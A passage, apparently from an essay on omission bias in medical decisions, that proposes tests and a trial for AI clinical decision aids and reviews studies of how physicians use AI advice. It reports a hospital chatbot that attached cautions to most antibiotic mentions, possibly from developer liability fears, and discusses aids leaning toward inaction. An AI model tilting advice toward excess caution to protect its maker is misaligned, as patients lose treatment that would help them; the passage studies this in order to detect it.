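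The patient's fear is evidence of what she wants, though acting on it looks like favoritism or timidity to anyone who sees only the chart. Compared with the gentler course, the strong one prevents 4 deaths but causes 30 cases of nerve pain. She should choose the gentler course if the pain is more than 4/30, or 13 percent, as bad to her as dying. Another patient with the same cancer who considers the pain 5 percent as bad as dying should choose the strong course.

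Reversing the default is a useful check on the doctor. If the patient were already on the strong course and tolerating it, he should still suggest switching to the gentler one, provided that her fear is really his reason and the remaining doses carry most of the risk. It is harder to tell whose interest he serves, because he may also want to avoid watching her suffer. He can settle most of this by telling her why he prefers the gentler course. If he doesn't, she won't know to tell him that she has changed her mind since her granddaughter was born.

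Her answer may depend on how he asks. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested almost exactly this trade-off, although their participants judged which treatment programs were more ethical to fund and weren't choosing for themselves. In each pair of programs for a fictional cancer, one saved more patients and the other prevented a symptom such as mouth sores or chest pain.

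Some participants chose the more ethical program or rated both. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing survival rate to make the two programs equally ethical. Suppose the program that leaves patients with sores actually saves 84 percent. Someone who writes that it would need to save only 82 percent must prefer it, while someone who writes 88 percent must prefer the other.

These methods should give the same result, but they didn't. In the first study, participants favored the program that saved more lives in 85 percent of pairs when they filled in the number, but in only 60 percent when they chose or rated. In the second, 138 students used both methods about two weeks apart, and the figures were 59 and 44 percent, so the majority preference reversed when the method changed.

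The students' individual answers were even less stable. Depending on the symptom, 40 to 51 percent of those with a clear preference both times reversed it. The method can't explain all of this, because many students changed in the direction opposite to Lemli and Landy's prediction. If indecision causes equal numbers of changes in each direction, it accounts for about three quarters of the reversals. The study didn't measure this directly, because no group answered the same question twice.

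A third study, by Lemli and Landy, compared harm from omission with harm from action. Some participants read that a program failed to relieve a symptom, and others read that the treatment caused the same problem as a side effect. Lemli and Landy had expected omission bias, but they found no detectable difference in ratings. This is limited evidence against the bias, because each person saw only one kind of harm and only 126 of 249 participants passed the comprehension check. Presentation did affect ratings. Participants rated the program that saved more lives as more ethical when they saw two programs side by side, but not when they saw them one at a time.

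The treatments were unfamiliar, and people probably have steadier views about things they have lived with. A woman who nursed her sister through years of pain may be more consistent than a student reading about a made-up cancer. Still, one answer to one question is weak grounds for giving up a 4 percent better chance of survival. Directly or through a decision aid, the doctor should show her both courses side by side and ask which she prefers, and separately ask how many more cures would make the pain worth risking. If her answers conflict, the doctor should discuss them with her before treating either as her wish.

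Lemli and Landy also suggest that presenting treatments one at a time could draw attention to quality of life, while presenting them together could draw attention to survival. A company could therefore influence patients' endorsements through its software's screen layout, without changing the harm weight.

### An insistent parent and a litigious family

In the two remaining cases, the doctor does too much. A father demands antibiotics for a child whose cold is almost certainly viral, and the doctor gives in. A family with a history of lawsuits brings in a grandmother with mild chest pain, and the doctor orders a scan that he wouldn't order for another patient with the same symptoms.

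Both doctors may pass the reversal test, because their choices depend on who is in the room and not on the default. If a colleague had already started the antibiotic or booked the scan, they would let it go ahead.

The father may be insisting because he knows something relevant. He may have noticed that the child breathes faster at night, or remember that the last cold turned into pneumonia. The doctor should ask, and examine the child again if the answer is worrying. If the father has nothing to add, his insistence shows how he feels but isn't evidence about the infection. Prescribing the antibiotic then shortens the argument for the doctor, but puts the child at risk of side effects and other people at risk from resistant bacteria.

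Endorsement gives the wrong result here if the father answers for the child, because he warmly endorses the prescription. Wilkinson and colleagues say doctors should often respect parents' wishes, but not a demand for treatment that poses a significant risk of serious harm to the child. One course of antibiotics probably doesn't pose that much risk. The AMA code contains a simpler reason to refuse. Doctors need not provide treatment they can't reasonably expect to work, and respecting autonomy doesn't mean giving people whatever they or their representatives request.

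A scan ordered for fear of a lawsuit protects the doctor, since the threat of a lawsuit is not evidence about the grandmother's heart. He has some claim to protect himself, and few people would object if that took only one more test on blood he had already drawn. But a scan that exposes her to radiation, or finds something harmless that leads to a biopsy, puts her at risk to protect him. A doctor who would be ashamed to tell her "I ordered this in case your son sues me" already knows what is wrong with ordering it.

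She may want the scan anyway. If she has heard the risks and a normal result would greatly relieve her, her wish is a reason to consider it that has nothing to do with the lawsuit. If she can't decide for herself, her son's request needs more scrutiny. The AMA's *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 2* recommends consulting an ethics committee when a representative's decision mainly serves someone other than the patient.

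### Where the three positions agree

The table shows the recommendations that follow from each position. The column for keeping doctors' tendencies is based on the best arguments for restraint and relationships, not on a defense of every habit doctors have.

| Case | Correct the tendency | Keep it | Let the patient's values decide | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner withheld after another patient's bleed | Prescribe if the drug leaves her better off | Prescribe; regret shouldn't change her treatment | Prescribe if her own weights favor it | Yes, unless she dreads bleeds |
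| Ventilator the doctor would not have started | Stop if it would be wrong to start today | Ask for a stronger reason to stop | Follow her view of stopping | No |
| Gentler chemotherapy for a known fear | Accept, counting her fear as part of the harm | Accept on the doctor's knowledge of her | Accept once she confirms it | Yes, except on whether to ask |
| Antibiotics for an insistent parent | Refuse | Refuse, but take time over the father's worry | Refuse, since others bear the harm | Yes |
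| Extra tests for a litigious family | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out unless she wants them | Mostly |

An aid trained to imitate the doctors in these cases would be worse than any of the three, because it would learn some of each habit, including the fear of lawsuits, which nobody in this debate defends.

The agreement may not hold if the cold isn't viral, if the bleed revealed a wider fault or if the doctor misremembers the patient's fear. People who disagree about one of these cases may be disagreeing about the facts, which they can check.

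The ventilator case is different because checking the facts won't settle the argument. Even so, 93 percent of physicians in the American survey agreed that doctors should always comply when a competent patient asks to stop, including many who thought withdrawing was morally worse than withholding. If the patient herself thinks withdrawing is worse, Baron's exception for patients with such values gives her doctor a reason to respect her view, as long as nobody else needs the machine.

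The dispute is mainly about patients who can't speak and have left no record of their views. For them, the case for treating withholding and withdrawing a ventilator as morally equivalent is stronger than the case against, so a decision aid should apply the same standard to both. It should also prompt the doctor to consider whether the prognosis has changed and what the family knows of the patient's wishes. A doctor who still wants a stronger reason to withdraw can then explain why to the family.

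## How to test a decision aid and its effect on care

A hospital that wants its software to apply the same standard to starting and stopping treatment has to check that it does. Testing the software alone takes a few days, testing doctors on written cases takes longer, and a trial with patients takes years. The hospital should run the tests in that order and drop the aid if it fails an early one.

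### Decide first what counts as right

The easiest standard is agreement with doctors, which Utah uses for the acne software. When doctors share a bias, this standard favors an aid with the same bias over one without it. Suppose a clinic's doctors have a harm weight of 2, with B = 8 and H = 2 as before, and their patients' probabilities of disease are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. An aid with a weight of 2 always agrees with the doctors, while an aid with a weight of 1 disagrees with them about every patient between 20 and 33 percent. The second aid therefore agrees only 87 percent of the time, below Utah's 95 percent target.

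*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, also separates agreement from accuracy. In the largest study it included, the AI's list of possible diagnoses contained the clinician's final diagnosis in 84.2 percent of visits. That agreement is a sign of accuracy only if the clinicians were right. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, likewise argues that imitating clinicians isn't enough to determine which treatment a patient should have.

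Doctors may also disagree too much to serve as a standard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), critical care physicians working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient. The researchers took their standard from five sepsis experts, who rated every possible plan before recruitment began. Rating the plans in advance is good practice because nobody can then adjust the standard to suit the aid, but five experts can still share a bias.

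A better standard combines evidence about outcomes with patients' own trade-offs. For warfarin, trials show how many strokes it prevents and how many bleeds it causes, and patients say how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. The tester should write both down before testing the aid. Where good trials don't exist, a guideline may have to serve as the standard, although its cut-off may reflect a judgment about how much harms count that the panel never stated.

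### Reverse the default in 200 cases

The tester then writes each case in paired frames and classifies each pair of answers as omission-biased, action-biased or consistent, as Lee and colleagues did. Each pair also needs the two questions about staying on or off the treatment, to detect an aid that answers "no" to everything.

If 60 of 200 pairs are omission-biased, the rate is 30 percent, and its 95 percent margin of error is

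1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points either way. The true rate for cases of this kind is therefore probably between 24 and 36 percent. This is precise enough to show that an aid has a problem, but not to rank it against another aid that scored 27 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, or 800. Asking about the same 200 pairs ten times doesn't help much, because it shows how steady the answers are on those pairs and adds no new patients.

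The tester should also compare the number of omission-biased pairs with the number of action-biased ones. An aid that answered erratically would produce about as many of each. If there are 60 omission-biased pairs and 20 action-biased ones, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance is less than 1 in 100,000, so the aid does lean toward inaction.

The test cases should come from the clinic's own patients, because the rate depends heavily on how closely balanced the options are. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the company updates the model, since further training can change its leaning.

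### Find the aid's harm weight

A rate of 30 percent doesn't show how much extra harm the aid would let a patient suffer to avoid acting. The harm weight does, and a tester can recover it from the probability of disease at which the advice changes. The treatment threshold with a harm weight was p* = wH / (wH + B). Solving it for w gives

w = p\*B / ((1 − p\*)H)

The tester takes one case, states the benefit and harm of treatment, and changes only the probability of disease, from 5 percent upward in steps of 5 points. A language model may answer differently each time, so the tester asks perhaps 20 times at each step. The switch point is the probability at which half of the answers recommend treatment. With B = 8 and H = 2, the results mean the following:

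| Advice switches to treatment at | Harm weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |

For a switch at 33 percent, the weight is (0.33 × 8) / (0.67 × 2), or about 2. If the tester knows only that the switch lies between 30 and 35 percent, the weight could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.2, so it is worth testing in smaller steps near the switch.

For a preventive drug, the tester varies the risk of the event instead and includes the patient's trade-off in the formula. Suppose warfarin would prevent two thirds of strokes and cause 14 extra bleeds per 100 people, and the patient considers a bleed 0.46 times as bad as a stroke. If the aid starts recommending warfarin when the stroke risk reaches 19 percent, its harm weight is (0.19 × 0.67) / (0.46 × 0.14), or about 2.

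Both calculations assume that the aid uses the tester's figures, but a language model may ignore the stated harm and rely on what it learned in training. If an unbiased model used a harm of 4 instead of the stated 2, it would also switch at 33 percent, and the tester would wrongly report a bias.

Testing the decision to stop treatment solves this problem. An aid with omission bias starts treatment when the odds of disease, p / (1 − p), are above wH/B. It stops treatment only when the odds are below H/(wB), because stopping is now the act. Dividing the first by the second cancels B and H:

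w = √(odds at the starting switch / odds at the stopping switch)

In the earlier example, a doctor with a weight of 2 started treatment at 33 percent (odds of 0.5) and stopped it at 11 percent (odds of 0.125). Dividing the first odds by the second gives 4, and the square root of 4 is the doctor's weight, 2. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 0.25, the ratio of harm to benefit behind the advice. An unbiased aid that used a harm of 4 would start and stop treatment at 33 percent, so its weight would be 1 and its ratio 0.5. In that case, the company should correct the aid's facts without changing its weight.

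Status quo bias could also separate the two switch points. To check for it, the tester adds a version in which the patient's prescription is about to run out. An aid with status quo bias will tend to renew the prescription.

### Change one personal detail at a time

A tester can also use the switch point to check whether the aid responds to the right facts about a patient, her family and her doctor. The tester adds one sentence to the case of the 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and measures the switch point again.

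| Added sentence | What it reveals | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| She has fallen twice since spring. | Her risk of a bleed | The estimate of harm |
| She has often said that she dreads a stroke more than death. | Her wishes | The value of preventing a stroke |
| Her doctor has known her for twenty years. | Nothing definite | Nothing, though the aid could ask what he knows |
| Her son sues hospitals for a living. | Her doctor's exposure to blame | Nothing |
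| Her doctor's last patient on warfarin had a bleed. | Her doctor's likely regret | Nothing |
| Her daughter teaches the piano. | Nothing | Nothing |

The daughter who teaches piano is a control, because any extra sentence may slightly change a language model's answer. The aid passes if the son's job moves the switch point no more than the daughter's does. In the simpler example, a shift from 20 to 25 percent would raise the harm weight from 1 to 1.33, which means the aid would count harm from treatment as a third worse because somebody might sue the doctor.

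An aid that ignores all six sentences also fails, because it misses the falls and the woman's wishes. Each time, the tester should ask for the aid's estimate of her bleeding risk as well as its advice. If the son's job raises the estimate, the aid has presented the doctor's legal risk as a medical one, and a doctor who reads only the estimate won't notice.

The company's own exposure to blame is harder to vary in a test, because it is present in every case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, may have found its effect in conversations between a chatbot and patients at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer has more to fear from a drug that hurts someone than from an unnecessary test,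 whose cost falls on patients and the health system.

The pattern fits that explanation, but a chatbot built without regard to lawsuits should also warn people about antibiotics, because doctors overuse them. A fairer test would describe a drug and a diagnostic procedure with the same expected benefit and the same risk of serious harm. If the aid still warned only about the drug, medical caution would be a poor explanation.

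### See what doctors do with the advice

Doctors who use an unbiased aid, one with a weight of 1, can still make biased decisions because they don't always accept its advice. The 1,000 patients spread between 20 and 33 percent lose 667 units when cautious doctors leave them untreated. If these doctors accept the unbiased aid's advice 60 percent of the time, the loss falls to 267 units. If unbiased doctors accept advice equally often from an aid with a weight of 2, the loss rises from zero to 400 units. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its doctors follow good advice to treat and how often they follow bad advice not to treat.

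Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied the second problem in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with a fictional disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

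| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of effectiveness, 0–100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

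When the drug worked, the false label kept about 34 of every 100 "less sensitive" patients from getting a treatment that raised their chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about 17 fewer of them would have recovered. An aid with omission bias could do similar damage by making treatment look less worthwhile than it is.

The physicians can be partly excused for being misled by the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so few that chance alone could easily make the recovery rates differ by 14 points. But these chance differences should cancel out across 105 physicians, and the ratings still differed by 18 points. The physicians who rated a useless drug at 47 or more have less of an excuse, since they saw about as many recoveries without it.

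Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the system may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no warning that the AI was experimental. The experiments had no group with labels from a human expert, so they can't show that the labels were persuasive because they came from an AI. The team had earlier found much the same behavior in ordinary internet users.

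Medical knowledge gives doctors only some protection against an AI's errors. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Those who were given AI advice with planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3 percent for their reasoning, while those given accurate advice averaged 84.9 percent. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted the AI, so the errors probably harmed the reasoning of those who did more than these averages show.

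Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians coped better with poor advice. They gave 228 critical care physicians hard sepsis cases, with recommendations from a system that did well on average but badly on complex patients. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal plan in 56.3 percent of decisions, compared with 31.8 percent if they had always followed the system. Many started from a weak recommendation and chose a better dose close to it.

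But 56.3 percent was not significantly better than the 47.1 percent that physicians achieved without AI. Physicians who saw only a list of options to avoid achieved 42.9 percent, significantly worse than those who saw a single recommendation. A hospital that tested only the software would have expected disastrous results when physicians used it. If a hospital had assumed that vaguer advice is safer, it would have chosen the list, which was the worse of the two designs.

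Doctors may also discount an aid more when it advises them to do something risky. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), 420 American physicians read about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. Some decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and others whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. The study used a sequential multiple-assignment randomized trial (SMART), which splits a written case into stages and randomizes each physician again at each stage.

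Physicians given the prescribing decision trusted the tool less, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and relied slightly more on their own examination. If this holds in practice, a doctor's reluctance to prescribe would be harder for an aid to correct than a reluctance to refer. The evidence is thin because the differences are small and come from exploratory analyses, the main measures of confidence showed no effect, and the physicians answered in 2023 and early 2024, when most had less experience with AI than they do now. Kim and colleagues also randomized whether the tool advised treatment. Comparing how often physicians overrode advice to treat and advice not to treat would have tested omission bias directly, but they analyzed other factors.

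More recent evidence suggests that the source of advice matters little to doctors. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate, whichever source they thought it came from. This is good news if the AI's advice is as good as the specialist's. It also means that doctors won't automatically be more suspicious when an aid advises against acting than when a colleague does.

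A hospital can borrow from these studies to design its own test. Wu and colleagues had each physician work both with and without AI, so they could compare each physician's performance under the two conditions. The hospital should also frame each case in two ways and show each doctor only one version, since a doctor who sees both will notice what is being tested. It should include some bad advice to act and some bad advice to wait. If doctors catch the bad advice to act much more often than the bad advice to wait, their own preference for inaction is influencing which advice they accept.

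Doctors should record their own decision before seeing the aid's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Warning doctors that the aid can err may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias students absorbed in an experiment where 175 of them classified imaginary tissue samples. Practicing doctors may respond differently.

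### Check whether doctors fear rejecting the advice

A doctor may follow an aid because rejecting it seems legally risky. Bettelheim (2026) reported on experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The first experiment appeared in NEJM AI in 2025 and a second in Nature Health in March 2026.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports on a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50 percent when an AI had missed the bleed too, and 72.9 percent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the lung cancer,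 78.7 percent sided with the patient after such a disagreement.

The regret threshold shows roughly how this could change a doctor's choices. Suppose a doctor's regrets match his patients' losses, with Rm = 8 for missing a disease and Rt = 2 for needless treatment, so that his threshold is 20 percent. Suppose also that his regret over a missed disease is proportional to his chance of losing in court. An AI warning that raises that chance from 56 to 73 percent then raises Rm to 10.4 and lowers his threshold to 2/12.4, or 16 percent. This is equivalent to a harm weight of 0.77. The real effect should be smaller, because doctors have other reasons to regret a missed disease.

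A doctor who used to hold back for fear of causing harm might therefore start to act for fear of ignoring the software. His patients would be better off if the aid's advice is sound, but he would still be protecting himself, and he would order a scan even when he had good reason to think the warning was false. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which extra scans and examinations cost money and frighten patients.

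Fear of lawsuits could also lead doctors to withhold treatment. In every disagreement that Bernstein's jurors judged, the radiologist had failed to act on a warning. They never judged a doctor who prescribed warfarin against an aid's advice and whose patient then bled. If jurors punished that doctor too, an aid with a harm weight of 2 would give doctors a legal reason to withhold the drug. Doctors would then be under pressure to follow whatever weight was built into the aid, even if the company hadn't noticed it.

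Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI made errors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the second experiment, in which 282 jurors judged the same brain bleed case. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when he had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Recording an independent decision first may therefore protect both the doctor's judgment and his position in court, though it takes more of his time. These jurors answered alone, without deliberating, and the AI was right in every disagreement they judged.

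The law is unsettled. A 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. If such a law protected doctors who follow an aid but not those who reject it, it would add to the pressure to follow it.

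A hospital can measure this pressure by giving doctors written cases. It tells a randomly chosen half that any rejection of the aid's advice will go into the patient's chart, and the other half that only a quality team will see it. If the first group rejects the advice less often but gives the same estimates of risk, its doctors are responding to who will see the rejection rather than to the patient.

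### A trial of the three positions

None of these tests can show whether patients end up better off. For that, a trial would randomly assign doctors, with their patients, to one of four arms:

- **Usual care:** no aid.
- **Corrected aid:** a harm weight of 1, with the average patient's view of how bad a bleed is.
- **Restrained aid:** the weight that best fits careful local doctors, with room for what they know about the patient. The designers would first remove any response to lawsuits, which nobody defends.
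- **Patient's aid:** a threshold calculated from each patient's own answers.

The trial should enroll patients whose advice depends on the choice of weight. If warfarin causes 14 extra bleeds per 100 people, the Nova Scotia answers imply a treatment threshold of 10 percent stroke risk for the average patient and 16 percent for the average physician. Patients between those figures would get opposite advice from the corrected and the restrained aid. If most patients in the trial were far outside that range, the aids would give them the same advice and the trial would show no difference between them.

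Chen and colleagues' experiment, which covered more than 10,000 visits, is a useful model. They randomly chose which physicians' patients could be offered the chatbot, then offered it to a random half of those patients. They found no sign that physicians treated their other patients differently. But their chatbot advised patients, and an aid that advises doctors could easily change how a doctor treats all patients, so the proposed trial should give each doctor only one kind of aid.

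The trial needs four kinds of outcome.

Researchers would measure **health** by adding up strokes, bleeds and deaths, once with the weights the average patient gives these events and once with each patient's own. They would need to ask every patient for her weights, but being asked might change what she tells her doctor. To check for this, they could ask a random half of the patients before the visit and the rest afterwards.

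**Overtreatment** includes tests and referrals as well as drugs. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), the tests and referrals that language models recommended in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians chose. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) offers the reason that a language model can list every possible test without penalty, while a physician has limited time and money. In the Chinese experiment, access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and raised the share with a test by 2.7. A trial that counted only drugs or only tests would have missed the opposite change and suggested restraint or overtreatment, respectively.

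**Patients' regret** should be measured after good outcomes as well as bad ones, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

**Trust** may fall when the aid openly contradicts the doctor. In an experiment described in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), 135 adults had a therapy session with a chatbot playing a doctor. When a second AI disagreed with the "doctor", participants saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. The Chinese patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their physician's advice. The trial should therefore record whether patients knew about a disagreement and whether they took the drug.

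The three positions predict different results:

| Outcome | Correct the tendency | Keep it | Let the patient's values decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, average patient's weights | Corrected aid does best | Restrained aid does at least as well, because published figures flatter treatment | Corrected aid may do best |
| Health, each patient's own weights | Corrected aid does nearly as well as the patient's aid | Restrained aid does nearly as well as the patient's aid | Patient's aid clearly does best |
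| Overtreatment | Corrected aid adds little | Restrained aid has the least | Patient's aid has the least, judged by her own threshold |
| Regret | No higher with the corrected aid | Lowest with the restrained aid, especially after bleeds | Lowest with the patient's aid |
| Trust | About equal | Highest with the restrained aid | Highest with the patient's aid |

A trial could detect differences in prescribing quickly. If 48 percent of patients in one arm and 36 percent in another got warfarin, as in Ontario before and some months after a bleed, a trial with about 260 patients per arm would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The resulting difference in strokes would be only about 1 percentage point over two years, and detecting that would take about 13,400 patients per arm. Both sample sizes would need to be larger because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment.

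Researchers could save money by counting prescriptions and using published trials to estimate the resulting strokes and bleeds. But that would assume the published figures are right, which is part of what defenders of restraint dispute. A small trial could first compare prescribing, regret and trust. If the groups differed, a larger trial could track strokes and bleeds through routine hospital records.

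The larger trial could also test the factual claim Baron's case depends on, that patients don't care whether an act or an omission caused a harm. Some patients would bleed on warfarin, and others would have strokes without it. Researchers could compare how much each group regrets the decision, after adjusting for how badly the event affected them. If those who bled regret it no more than those who had strokes, that would support Baron's claim. If they regret it much more, an aid with a fixed weight of 1 leaves out something patients care about.
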